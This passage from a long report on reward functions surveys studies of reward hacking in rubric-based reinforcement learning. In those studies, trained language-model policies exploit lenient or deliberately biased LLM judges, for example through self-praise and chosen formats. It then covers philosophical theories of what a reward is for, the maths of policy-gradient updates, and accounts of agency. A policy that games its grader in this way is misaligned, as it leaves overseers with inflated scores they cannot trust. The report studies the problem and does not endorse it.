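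Measured against the panel's majority vote, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. For science, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. Training can exploit wrong acceptances, and it did so with the weak judge. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the weak judge newly counted as satisfied. The share of these that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

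The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but both judges made the same kinds in similar proportions. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited the answer with something it didn't state, as the lenient judge did with bleach. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted something on the right topic that didn't make the required point. More training increased the number of errors but didn't change the proportions much.

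The second cause remained when the judge was strong. In medicine, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete, but they were less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics may explain this, because 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong. The evidence is correlational, and the researchers trained each configuration only once, but it suggests that a more accurate judge would not solve the problem unless someone also rewrote the rubrics.

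Rubric rewards also produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. A constant difference in strictness between the judges would not explain these results, because the two scores would still rise and fall together.

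The attempted remedy was to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion always earned reward. Dropping about half the criteria raised the largest model's score from the stronger judge on science questions from 50.4% to 57.4%, averaged over the last third of training. In most cases the peak scores barely changed, and the method mainly slowed the decline that followed.

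A policy does not always learn to exploit a flaw in its judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were particular words, a blessing, self-praise and a specific format, each tested on two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It began earlier when the feature tended to appear in good answers at the start of training, perhaps because training reinforced the feature along with whatever made those answers good. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare for training to reinforce it. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a health benchmark from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the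 bonus raised it to 47.4.

As with other reward models, a judge's measured accuracy does not fully predict these effects. *Checking the Checkers* describes a judge that works through a checklist and trains better policies than specialised reward models do, despite being less accurate on a standard benchmark. The review also describes policies trained against judges that reason before scoring. Their answers fooled the gold judge as well, so its score kept rising even though the policies were exploiting its errors. In most of these experiments the gold standard is itself a language model, so agreement between the two judges may mean only that they share a weakness.

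## Whether a reward function can have a purpose without selection

The reward functions that engineers write, search for or fit to people's judgements all have an intention behind them, a history of selection, or both. Whether an intention alone is enough to give a reward function a purpose, and whether one with neither could still have a purpose, depends on what gives things purposes in general.

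Four versions of the cleaning robot's reward illustrate the disagreement. The code for each is the single line `return dust`, which makes the reward equal to the dust count.

- The typed file: an engineer who wants clean floors has just written the line, and nobody has run it.
- The accidental file: a program that tests disks fills one with random letters and spaces, and a stretch of them happens to read `return dust`.
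- The winning file: a search tried a thousand rewards, compared them by how clean the robots left the floors, and kept this one.
- The copied file: another team copies the winning file into a project that tests whether learning algorithms exploit loopholes. The team hopes to catch a robot shaking dust out of its bin and collecting it again.

### A purpose from the file's own past

Selected-effects theories tie purposes to history. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) defends a version that covers tools, words and customs as well as organs. On its definition, a thing has the purpose of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F and exists because they did. Later writers call this a direct function. The winning file gets one as soon as the engineers copy it into further training runs because robots trained on it left clean floors. The typed file is not a copy of anything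 and has done nothing, so it has no direct function, and neither does the accidental file.

Millikan's main argument that purpose depends on history is that other theories cannot explain why a broken can opener keeps its purpose. Its resemblance to working can openers does not explain this, since driftwood can look just like an oar without being one. The typical behaviour of a kind does not explain it either, because a typical mating display may fail to attract a mate.

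Millikan also argues that theories based on what a thing tends to do implicitly rely on history. A mouse tends to escape from cats, but not under water or without oxygen, so the theorist has to add "under normal conditions". She concludes that these must be something like the conditions in which earlier mice benefited from the tendency. Defining them as the conditions in which the mouse works properly would be circular. They cannot be the average conditions for mice either, because if someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, the survivor's normal conditions would not change. For the winning file, the normal conditions would be the rooms, the robot and the learning algorithm used in the search.

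Requiring copying seems odd, though, because a search could erase each loser and leave the winner where it was. The philosopher Garson drops the requirement in his generalised selected-effects theory, which says a trait's function is an activity that led it to reproduce more, or to last longer, than others in a population. Some neurons outlast their neighbours because of what they do. An infant may learn that a piercing cry brings its father, and this cry then replaces others. Garson thinks both the neurons and the cry can gain functions, even though neither has offspring.

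Critics reply that this gives functions to too many things. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, but resisting erosion is not the function of hardness, and a rock that crumbles has not malfunctioned. Garson first answered that rocks on a beach don't affect one another's survival, so they aren't a population. His critics then pointed to rocks that do affect one another's survival, by smashing into each other as they roll down a mountain. His latest definition requires members of the same type that affect one another's prospects through their use of a common resource, as when one animal drinks water that another needs. He also points out that requiring copying does not solve the problem. In an example he takes from Kenneth Schaffner, a machine happens to duplicate smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones, so smoothness spreads by copying even though it does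 not seem to have a function.

A search over reward functions fits Garson's definition if the candidates compete for one place, since choosing one excludes the others. But if the engineers keep every candidate that scores above a fixed mark, and have ample disk space and computing time for all of them, each candidate survives or not regardless of the others, like a rock on a beach. The survivors then seem to have no selected function, which is awkward because the engineers kept every one of them for producing clean floors.

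Christopher Boorse's example of a gas hose, which Butlin discusses, is an objection to Larry Wright's older theory that, roughly, a thing has a purpose if it persists because of its effects. A hose leaks, and the leak persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but poisoning people is not the leak's purpose. Reward code could contain something similar, such as an error that crashes the only test that would have revealed it.

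Butlin gives the reply of the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who lists particular processes that create functions, including natural selection and learning from feedback, rather than trying to repair Wright's general definition. Shea includes these processes because they produce complex systems that can reliably bring about outcomes in varied circumstances. His list excludes a leak that nobody can repair, because the leak does not come from such a process. Garson's definition also excludes it, because a single leak has no rivals.

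Neither reply helps when the error determines which candidate is selected. Suppose one of the thousand candidates crashes the program that scores floors, and the program then records full marks by default. The search keeps this candidate over the other 999 because of the crash. On Garson's definition, the reward's purpose is then to crash the scoring program, but the engineers would say that the reward was broken.

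### A purpose passed on by an intention

A newly typed reward function has no history of use, but its engineer does have a history, and it may get its purpose from her. Millikan's definition allows a new thing to take its purpose, called a derived function, from whatever produced it. For the new thing to have the purpose of bringing about some effect F, its producer must have that purpose and must normally achieve it by making things of this kind.

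Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* uses Millikan's example of a chameleon to explain how something can have a purpose without having been selected for it. The mechanism that rearranges pigment in the chameleon's skin has the purpose of matching the skin to whatever the animal is sitting on. This is a relational function because it specifies a relation rather than a particular colour. On a green-brown background, the mechanism's purpose is to produce green-brown skin, even if no earlier chameleon sat on anything like it. The new pattern has its own purpose, to hide the chameleon from predators, although natural selection never acted on that pattern.

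A product inherits only the purposes that its producer achieves by making it. A bee that has found nectar dances, which makes other bees fly to the nectar and bring it back to the hive. The mechanism behind the dance has three purposes, which are to produce the dance, to send bees to the nectar, and to bring nectar into the hive. The dance inherits the last two. By contrast, a waterfowl's feathers keep it warm and keep it afloat, but neither is a means to the other.

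Millikan holds that human intentions have purposes that match their contents, so an engineer's intention to get clean floors has the purpose of producing clean floors. The engineer writes a reward function to train a robot to clean them, so even before anyone runs it, the reward function inherits the purposes of training the robot to clean and producing clean floors.

The reward function would have these purposes even if the engineer had mistyped the line as `return -dust`, which would teach the robot to avoid dust. Roloff points out that Millikan requires only that the producer work in approximately the normal way. Without that allowance, a false belief could not inherit the purposes that beliefs have. Millikan also recalls Christopher Robin saying of his brake for a train, "It's a very good brake, but it hasn't worked yet." She says the joke is in his calling it very good, not in his calling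 it a brake. She leaves "approximately" undefined and accepts borderline cases where the producer has partly failed. If the engineer fell asleep on the keyboard after typing `ret`, Millikan's definition might not settle whether the engineer had produced a defective reward function or none at all.

Garson calls derived functions a cumbersome addition, because Millikan first denies functions to things that are not copies and then finds another way to give them functions. Roloff replies that a derived function only redescribes a producer's function in a particular situation. Anyone who accepts that chameleon skin is for matching the background has already accepted that this green-brown pattern is for hiding this chameleon. That answer works well for chameleons, but it works for engineers only if we also accept Millikan's claim that intentions get their purposes from histories of selection.

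Garson and David Papineau tried to find a case that only the generalised theory could handle. Dopamine is normally released after a rewarding experience, but some drugs cause its release without one, which reinforces drug-seeking. Garson and Papineau argue that the reinforced connections in the brain are for getting the drug, but cannot have a derived function because the mechanism is not operating normally. Roloff answers that only the source of the dopamine is unusual, and that it reinforces the connections in the usual way, so the process is close enough to normal for its products to have derived functions. The same question would arise if a loose wire sent a robot a reward signal whenever it spun: would its tendency to spin have a derived function?

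A reward function can therefore have a purpose without any selection among reward functions. On Millikan's theory, that purpose still depends on selection somewhere, because it comes from the engineer's intention, which gets its own purpose from the selection history of the mechanisms that produced it.

### Swampman and the accidental file

The disk-testing program has a purpose too, but it does not achieve that purpose by making rewards for robots, so it has no relevant purpose to pass on to the accidental file. On Millikan's theory, that file has no purpose, although it matches the typed file letter for letter.

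Donald Davidson's Swampman, an imaginary being who forms by chance in a swamp and matches Davidson molecule for molecule, poses the same problem for living things. Millikan considers a similar double of her reader. On her theory, the thing in the double's chest is not for pumping blood and its eyes are not for seeing. Many people find this hard to accept, since the thing in its chest pumps blood as well as the reader's heart does.

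Millikan compares the double to fool's gold, which only looks like gold. She takes useful behaviour to be a sign of purpose and not the purpose itself, just as litmus paper turning red is a sign of acidity and not acidity itself. She adds that nothing in the double could be defective, because without a history there is no standard for its parts to fall short of. She means her definition to identify what purposes are, as "H₂O" identifies what water is, and not what people have in mind when they use the word. *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023) repeats the complaint that William Harvey identified the heart's function two centuries before Darwin. Millikan's distinction also answers this complaint, since people identified water long before they knew its chemistry.

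Millikan also says that in the actual world, anything that seems as purposeful as the double has the right kind of history, so appearances are a reliable guide. That may be true of hearts, but not of short pieces of code. The line `return dust` is one of $27^{11}$, or about $5.6 \times 10^{15}$, possible 11-character strings of lowercase letters and spaces. A program that wrote a billion random strings of that length per second would produce the line about every 64 days on average. This doesn't refute Millikan's definition, which she says does not rest wholly on such accidents being unlikely. But it does mean that nobody could tell from a short reward function alone whether it had a purpose.

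In *Function as Design versus Function as Usefulness*, Christensen and Bickhard object that purposes based on history make no causal difference. A robot trained on the accidental file would learn the same things as one trained on the typed file. Selected-effects theorists can grant this. For Garson, a statement about function explains why a thing exists, and an engineer's wish for clean floors explains why the typed file exists but not why the accidental one does.

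In a related objection, Christensen and Bickhard argue that a new trait must already be useful before selection can favour it, and that being useful is already a way of being good. García-Valdecasas and Deacon describe selection as a passive filter that lets through traits that already work. In the search, the winning file produced a good robot during its trial, before anyone had chosen to keep the file. On a selected-effects theory, the file's own history had not yet given it the purpose of producing clean floors.

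But usefulness alone seems too weak to establish a purpose. Capraru's *Teleological functional explanations* gives the example of Bertrand Russell, whose smoking habit once saved his life because he had moved to the smoking section of a plane that crashed. Smoking was useful to him then, but its purpose was not to help him survive plane crashes.

### Whose intention counts

Intention theories hold that every artefact's purpose is a design function, like the thermostat's, and none of them needs a claim about evolution. Artiga notes in *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* that such theories easily account for inventions. Gideon Sundback's first zip was for fastening clothes, and an earlier prototype would have had the same purpose even if it did not work. The theories also cover things that can never work, such as an amulet against the evil eye. In the version that Wybo Houkes and Pieter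 Vermaas developed, an artefact's purpose depends on a plan for using it. The engineer has such a plan for the typed file, since she means to load it, train a robot and put the robot on dirty floors.

Beth Preston, whose work Artiga discusses, denies that a designer's intention is enough to give an artefact a function. She recognises two kinds of function, one from a history of reproduction and the other from what a thing actually contributes to a larger system. A new device that has never been able to work has neither, whatever its inventor hoped. Preston admits that it is tempting to say such devices have functions, but she accepts that her theory excludes them because she thinks no theory can satisfy every reasonable demand. On her view, a newly typed `return -dust` does not have the purpose of keeping floors clean. That makes it hard to say why the minus sign is a mistake, and Artiga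 counts such cases against her theory.

Preston also argues that people may keep making a thing because of tradition or respect for authority, without intending or expecting it to have its supposed effect. Engineers could similarly keep a term in a reward function only because it was in the file they inherited. Artiga replies that the objection works only against theories on which the intention must also explain why people keep making the thing.

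Something can also have a purpose that nobody intended. A totem pole may strengthen a group's sense of identity even if nobody in the group intends it to. Similarly, nobody had aimed for the thirst penalty in the search by Singh and colleagues. The researchers intended the whole reward to increase eating, so an intention theory can assign a purpose to the whole reward more easily than to the penalty.

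For Artiga, a person's intention can give an object a purpose only if the person has some control over the object, for example by making, moving or deliberately preserving it. If he decided from his living room that the Eiffel Tower is a huge bird's nest, his decision would not give the tower that purpose. An engineer who finds the accidental file and installs it has such control over it, so her intention gives it a purpose from then on.

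Artiga's own theory combines intention with reproduction. In a clear case of artefact function, people intend a thing to do F, and they have made more things of that kind partly because earlier ones did F. Either condition alone is enough for a marginal function. The winning file becomes a clear case once engineers start to copy it, while the typed file is marginal. Artiga defends this ranking by pointing out that a merely intended purpose often explains little about an object. For example, the purpose of warding off the evil eye explains almost nothing about an amulet's shape. The typed file is different, because the engineer's aim explains its text very well.

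The original designer's intention may matter little to the copied file's purpose. Artiga gives the example of the Post-it note, whose inventor, Spencer Silver, was trying to develop a super-strong adhesive. Users gave the notes the purpose they have now. The loophole-testing team can likewise give the copied file a new purpose without editing it.

### What the file does now

Robert Cummins's causal-role theory explains what a system can do by dividing the task among its parts. A part's function is its contribution to that task, regardless of its history or anyone's intentions. A training system can turn an untrained robot into one that removes dust, and the reward function contributes by supplying numbers to the learning algorithm. If an engineer installed the typed file and the accidental file in identical systems, the two files would have the same function.

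Critics say that this makes functions too easy to acquire. Millikan points out that clouds contribute rain to the water cycle but have no purpose. In *Rethinking Biological Functions*, Dong and Piccinini make a similar complaint about neurons, which produce heat as well as electrical signals. The theory also seems to rule out malfunction, since a part that cannot make a contribution has no function to fail at. On this theory, if `return -dust` were installed in a training system, it would have the function of teaching robots to avoid dust, and it would perform that function well.

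One reply is that the theory was never about purposes. Garson follows Karen Neander in separating two senses of "function" in biology. In the minimal sense, a function is any activity that a structure makes possible. A crushed kneecap has not malfunctioned in this sense; it just no longer permits the same activities. A part can malfunction only in the second sense, called proper function.

Brandon Conley (2023) gives a bolder reply, which Dong and Piccinini summarise. He holds that a part malfunctions when it fails to play the role that similar parts play in similar systems. If robots trained on dust counts usually learn to clean, then `return -dust` malfunctions when a robot trained on it doesn't. But Conley's critics can ask, as Millikan does about can openers, which similarities matter. His view also makes malfunction depend on what usually happens. If most robots trained on dust counts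 learned to shake out their bins, a dust count that led to this behaviour would be playing its usual role, and so would not be malfunctioning.

Goal-contribution theories are narrower because they count only contributions to goals as functions. Dong and Piccinini define a biological function as a regular contribution by a type of trait to an organism's survival, development or reproduction, or to helping others. A headache that sends someone to the pharmacy just before a bomb destroys her office has saved her life, but that isn't a regular contribution. Dong and Piccinini say that a mutation that lets a bacterium digest a new sugar can have a function before any selection, and so can a newly invented tool. A file that nobody has run contributes nothing, though, so its function would have to come from the regular contributions of other files of its type.

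In Bence Nanay's version, as Capraru describes it, an artefact has the function of producing an effect if producing it would contribute to its users' goals. The typed file therefore has a purpose immediately, even with the minus sign. Taken literally, this version also implies that the engineer's coffee cup has the function of training robots, because it would contribute to her goals if it did so.

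Matteo Mossio and others have developed organisational theories, on which a thing has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains it. A heart, for example, helps to maintain the body, which maintains the heart. Most reward files are not in such a loop, but one could be. Suppose that sales of the robot pay for the servers that store its reward function. The file's function would then be whatever it does to keep the company going. If customers liked robots that always looked busy, its function could be to teach the robots to shake out their bins.

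Capraru objects that some purposes lie outside any such loop. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* may change a mouse's behaviour in a way that spreads the parasite. The change seems to be for spreading the parasite, even though it doesn't help to maintain the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together.

Theories based on the present have the advantage of explaining why some failures are worse than others, since they derive norms from what keeps an organism going. Christensen and Bickhard complain that, on selected-effects theories, mild shortsightedness is as much a dysfunction as total heart failure. Failures of reward functions also differ in severity, as counting an occasional speck of dust twice matters less than teaching a robot to empty its bin onto the floor. But an engineer who traces a reward's purpose to an intention or a search can still rank failures by how they affect the floor,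 so this advantage does not settle what the reward is for.

### Why learning should matter

The same dispute arises over states inside an agent. Butlin describes Fred Dretske's example of a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird learns to peck when it is in that state because the pellets taste good and the state correlates with their presence. Dretske held that this gives the state the function of indicating red pellets, and that learning of this kind is necessary for action.

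Daniel Dennett asked why learning must connect the state to the behaviour, when evolution or a designer could do so. Butlin's simple reply, which he finds unsatisfying, is that without the learning requirement, thermostats and plants would count as agents. A thermostat's designer makes its response to cold switch on the heating. The scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, must have some internal state that varies with the season and causes the change. It seems wrong to call either an agent, but this does not explain why learning makes the difference.

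Butlin suggests that autonomy might be part of the explanation. He takes his sense of the term from the computer scientists Russell and Norvig: an agent is autonomous to the extent that it does not depend on its designers' knowledge or, more generally, on the information that went into its original form. The bird learned about red pellets for itself, whereas a thermostat's designer already knew what its internal state would indicate. Butlin says that a full defence of the requirement would need more than this, but he accepts the requirement for the sake of argument so that he can examine another part of Dretske's theory.

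The appeal to autonomy is more convincing as an argument about agency than about purpose. The thermostat's internal state has the job of turning on the heating whether or not the thermostat is an agent, so Dennett's challenge still applies to anyone who claims that only learning can give a state a purpose.

Autonomy seems more relevant to a neural network, because its engineers may not know which internal pattern responds to dust, in which case they cannot have chosen it for the job. But derived functions weaken this argument as well. The chameleon's skin gives a purpose to a pattern that nobody chose, and engineers who set up a learning algorithm to find whatever indicates dust may do the same. Their intention would then explain why some pattern has the job of indicating dust, even though learning determined which one.

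Dretske wrote in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and an artificial thing cannot be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising, since Dretske had earlier discussed learning in artificial neural networks. People can build a system that then learns, and its states can get their functions from both design and learning.

### Verdicts on the four files

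The theories give these answers about what each file is for:

| Theory | Typed, never run | Accidental | Winner of the search | Copied to test for loopholes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected effects, direct functions only | Nothing | Nothing | Clean floors, once engineers copy it for that effect | Clean floors |
| Selected effects with derived functions | Clean floors | Nothing | Clean floors | Clean floors and exposing loopholes |
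| Generalised selected effects | Nothing, from its own history | Nothing | Clean floors, if the candidates competed | Clean floors, until selection in the new project changes this |
| Intention and use plans | Clean floors | Nothing, until someone adopts it | Clean floors | Exposing loopholes |
| Intention and reproduction combined | Clean floors, marginally | Nothing, until someone adopts it | Clean floors, as a clear case once copied | Both, each marginally |
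| Causal role | Whatever it can contribute once installed | The same as the typed file, if installed in the same system | Its contribution to training robots | Its contribution to the test |
| Goal contribution | Nothing yet, or clean floors on Nanay's version | Nothing, until it serves someone's goals | Clean floors | Exposing loopholes |
| Organisational | Nothing | Nothing | Whatever helps to maintain a system that maintains it, if there is one | The same as for the winner |

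Some of these disagreements are about words. Millikan regards Cummins's theory as a good account of what a thing functions as, which is compatible with her account of what it is for. She and Cummins can agree about everything the winning file does. Garson and Roloff differ over whether a learned behaviour has a function of its own or one derived from the learning mechanism, but in ordinary cases they would count the same behaviours as failures. Intention theorists and Millikan agree about the typed file. They would disagree if Swampman had typed it, because on Millikan's theory his intentions, unlike those of any actual engineer, have no purposes to pass on.

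Other disagreements affect which rewards count as malfunctioning. If the engineer types `return -dust`, the file is defective on intention theories and on Millikan's. On Preston's theory, and on causal-role theory without Conley's addition, the file is not a failed attempt at anything. Anyone who calls the minus sign a bug before running the code is judging it by what the engineer meant.

The winning file raises a different problem, because a search can favour a part of a reward function that nobody intended. An engineer who judges parts only by intentions might delete a thirst penalty as clutter, even though, on a selected-effects theory, the penalty was performing its function.

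The theories disagree most about the copied file. Suppose a robot in the second project learns to shake out its bin. On an intention theory, the reward has worked because it has exposed a loophole. On a theory based only on the file's own history, it has failed because it hasn't produced clean floors. With derived functions, both judgements are correct, since the file has one purpose from its ancestors and another from the team that copied it. Garson accepts such conflicts, and gives the example of the brain's reward system, which may have evolved to pursue food and sex but acquired the function of pursuing cocaine during one person's life. For the loophole-testing team, the purpose that matters is the one it gave the file, and calling the reward broken would only confuse the team's results.

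Failing to achieve an agreed purpose isn't always a malfunction. Roloff's example is a coffee machine that isn't broken but makes no coffee because there is none in it. A dust count connected to a dead sensor is similar, and so is the winning file when it is paired with a learner that wasn't part of its search. But if the file's owners meant it to work with any algorithm, they could fairly call it defective.

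## How a reward changes the agent trained on it

Whatever its purpose, a reward function affects an agent only through a learning algorithm. Engineers train both robots and language models with policy-gradient methods, a common family of these algorithms. These methods make an agent more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a lot of reward, which is why people compare them to natural selection. A single update is simple enough to work out by hand.

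### One update by hand

Suppose the cleaning robot begins each run by either heading for the rug or staying in the hallway. Its policy stores a score $y$ for each behaviour and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_b e^{y_b}}$$

Both scores start at zero, so each behaviour has a probability of 50%. The robot happens to head for the rug and receives a reward $R$ of 1. The algorithm then changes the score of each behaviour $b$ by

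$$\Delta y_b = \eta\,R\,\big(\mathbb{1}[b=a]-\pi(b)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the behaviour the robot tried, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathbb{1}[b=a]$ is 1 for that behaviour and 0 for the other. With a step size of 1, the rug's score rises by 0.5 and the hallway's falls by 0.5. The new probability of heading for the rug is

$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.73$$

A reward of 0 would have left the probability unchanged, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to 0.27. The calculation uses only the behaviour, its probability and the value of the reward, and includes no information about dust.

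If the robot had stayed in the hallway and earned 1, the probability of staying there would have risen to 73% instead. A single update can therefore strengthen a behaviour that is no better than the alternative. To reduce this effect, engineers usually subtract an estimate of the average reward from the reward received and train on the difference, called the advantage. If both behaviours always earn 1, the advantage is zero and neither probability changes.

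The size of an update also depends on how likely the behaviour already was. For a robot that headed for the rug 95% of the time, the same reward of 1 would raise the rug's score by only 0.05.

### From updates to selection

The link to natural selection appears when we average over everything the robot might have tried. Let $r_b$ be the average reward for behaviour $b$, and let $\bar r$ be the policy's average reward over all its behaviours. With a step size of 1, the expected change in the score of behaviour $a$ is

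$$\sum_b \pi(b)\,r_b\,\big(\mathbb{1}[a=b]-\pi(a)\big) = \pi(a)\,(r_a-\bar r)$$

Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compare this with the replicator equation, which describes how competing types spread through a population:

$$\dot\pi(a) = \pi(a)\,(r_a-\bar r)$$

The dot means rate of change, $\pi(a)$ is now type $a$'s share of the population, and $r_a$ is how well that type does. A type's share grows when it does better than average and shrinks when it does worse.

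The right-hand sides match, but the policy gradient gives the change in a score, while the replicator equation gives the change in a share. Under the softmax rule, shares respond to scores as follows:

$$\dot\pi(a) = \pi(a)\Big(\dot y_a - \sum_b \pi(b)\,\dot y_b\Big)$$

If each score grew at the rate $r_a$, this would be the replicator equation. The ordinary policy gradient is slightly different because it also multiplies each score's growth by $\pi(a)$.

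The natural policy gradient removes that factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the probabilities change, rather than the scores. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) sets out the algebra. The ordinary gradient equals $F r$, where $r$ lists the average rewards and $F = \mathrm{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$. The natural gradient multiplies this by the inverse of $F$, which leaves $r$ plus a constant that is added to every score and doesn't affect the probabilities. Each score then grows at the rate of its reward, and the shares follow the replicator equation exactly.

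The replicator equation and the ordinary gradient favour the same behaviours at different speeds. Suppose heading for the rug earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 1%, while staying in the hallway earns 0. The probability of heading for the rug initially grows at a rate of 0.0099 under the replicator equation and about 0.0002 under the ordinary gradient, roughly 50 times slower. When both behaviours have a probability of 50%, the ordinary gradient is half as fast as the replicator equation.

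A policy-gradient learner can be slow to adapt when its reward changes. Hennes and colleagues consider a game in which a learner wins by matching its opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then, an ordinary policy-gradient learner rarely plays tails, so its score for tails recovers slowly. When the researchers added a third option that always lost, the learner's shortfall against the best fixed choice grew in proportion to the length of the game, while that of an algorithm closely related to the replicator equation stayed constant. An engineer who corrects a reward function halfway through training may face the same problem, because the old reward may have made the right behaviour rare.

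Language models show a similar pattern in theory. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards. If the grader makes no errors, the method reduces to replicator-type selection, which shifts probability from answers that score below average to those that score above it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The replicator equation describes a population, but training usually changes one system. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) gives an example of how much this difference can matter. An environment rewards completing a task in 80% of generations and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. All copies of an agent face the same conditions in each generation, and only those that choose the rewarded action reproduce.

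A copy that always chooses the task has the best chance of reward, at 80%. But if every copy does so, the line dies out the first time the environment rewards conduct. The line grows fastest in the long run if 80% of its copies choose the task and 20% choose conduct, although each copy then has only a 68% chance of reward. A network trained by policy gradient on the same rewards would move towards always choosing the task, because that has the highest average reward and one bad run does not destroy the network. A reward function and a natural environment can therefore select different policies even if they reward the same acts equally often.

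Variation also has a different source. Genetic mutations arise whether or not they would help, while a policy gradient gives the direction in which to move each parameter. Chance still plays a role, because the robot must happen to try a behaviour before a reward can strengthen it.

The worked example also gave each behaviour its own score, but a neural network uses the same parameters for many behaviours, so a reward for crossing one room can change what the robot does in a room it has never entered. In a footnote to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner describes someone who already runs away from wolves. A frightening encounter with a bear could teach that person to run from large furry animals in general, because the lesson builds on a concept the person already has.

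Credit also spreads across the actions in a run. If the robot bumps a chair on its way to the rug and the run earns a high total, a simple policy gradient makes the bump more likely too. Over many runs these effects should mostly cancel out, but some useless habits may survive because they share parameters with useful ones. On a selected-effects theory of function, a habit that survived in this way has no function. Inferring a purpose for every tendency in a trained network's behaviour is therefore risky.

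### Functions in the parts, goals in the whole

Butlin accepts that learning can give purposes to parts of a system, but he thinks that a system needs more than this to have goals. A heart has a purpose without having a goal. On his account, a system has goals, and is therefore an agent, only if it meets two conditions:

- Learning has led it to produce some of its outputs selectively in response to inputs.
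- That learning is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that it uses information about how outputs change later inputs and works to increase a certain kind of feedback over a whole episode.

Butlin proposes the second condition because of AlexNet, a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. After training, some pattern inside the network might occur when it receives pictures of pandas and cause it to answer "panda". The pattern has this effect because its connection to the answer helped during training, so AlexNet meets Fred Dretske's requirements for agency. But AlexNet's answer does not affect which image comes next, so it cannot have learned to give one answer to get a better chance later. Butlin concludes that Dretske's requirements are too easy to meet.

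| System | Does it have goals, on Butlin's account? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier such as AlexNet | No | Its outputs do not affect its later inputs |
| Learner that repeatedly chooses between slot machines | Not generally | Its choices do not change its situation |
| Planner that uses a model supplied by a programmer | No | It does not learn |
| DQN and other reinforcement learners that act over several steps | Yes | They learn which actions lead to later reward |
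| System trained to copy such a learner | No | Its own training ignored the later effects of actions |
| Language model trained only to predict text | No | Its predictions did not affect later training inputs |

By this standard, the one-step example above does not give the robot a goal, since it is like a choice between two slot machines. The three-step run earlier in the report is different, because the robot must cross bare floorboards before it can collect dust. An algorithm can take such delays into account without representing them explicitly. Monte Carlo control, for example, averages the total reward that followed each action, and Butlin counts this as enough.

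The copying system is the hardest case to accept, because it could behave exactly like the original robot and yet have no goals, while the original does. Butlin holds that a system's history matters because it explains the system's actions and sets a standard for judging them. Suppose both robots move to a house with a clean rug and head for it. The original has done badly by the standard of reward, but the copy has done what its training rewarded, which was matching the original. This is a reason to distinguish them, though the distinction would not help predict where either robot will go.

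A language model adds each word it produces to its input, but learning to predict text does not train it to steer its future inputs, because the next piece of training data does not depend on its prediction. A translation program that compares several whole sentences before choosing one is not steering its future inputs either, since the sentence is its output and the program does not select it for its effect on later inputs. Butlin's conclusion dates from 2022 and applies only to models trained by prediction.

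His conditions suggest a different answer for many current models. When engineers train a model on a score for its complete answer, its early words affect what it can write later, and training adjusts the model based on the final result. This is even clearer for a model trained to use tools, because it may run a search only to get information for a later step.

An agent can have a goal in this sense without having it in mind. Butlin says he is not describing how a person consciously pursues something or how an animal acts deliberately instead of out of habit. So a robot's actions can count as successful if they bring more reward, even if the robot contains no representation of reward.

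### Whether the agent comes to want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish was probably thinking about rubbish, so the reward would strengthen thoughts about rubbish, whereas someone who eats a pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be strengthens thoughts about reward. An agent can therefore come to seek reward, but Turner thinks this is most likely if it was already making decisions for the sake of reward.

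One objection is that training selects agents for high reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner replies that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes, yet people do not care primarily about that. He adds that selecting for reward also selects for whatever reliably comes with it. If an agent receives reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training equally favours agents that want reward, the goal or red objects.

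The replicator equation supports this second reply because it contains only the reward that each behaviour earns, not the agent's reasons for it. But for the same reason, selection is not evidence against reward-seeking either. Turner must also claim that thoughts about reward are rare or weak when training starts, and the strongest replies are objections to that claim.

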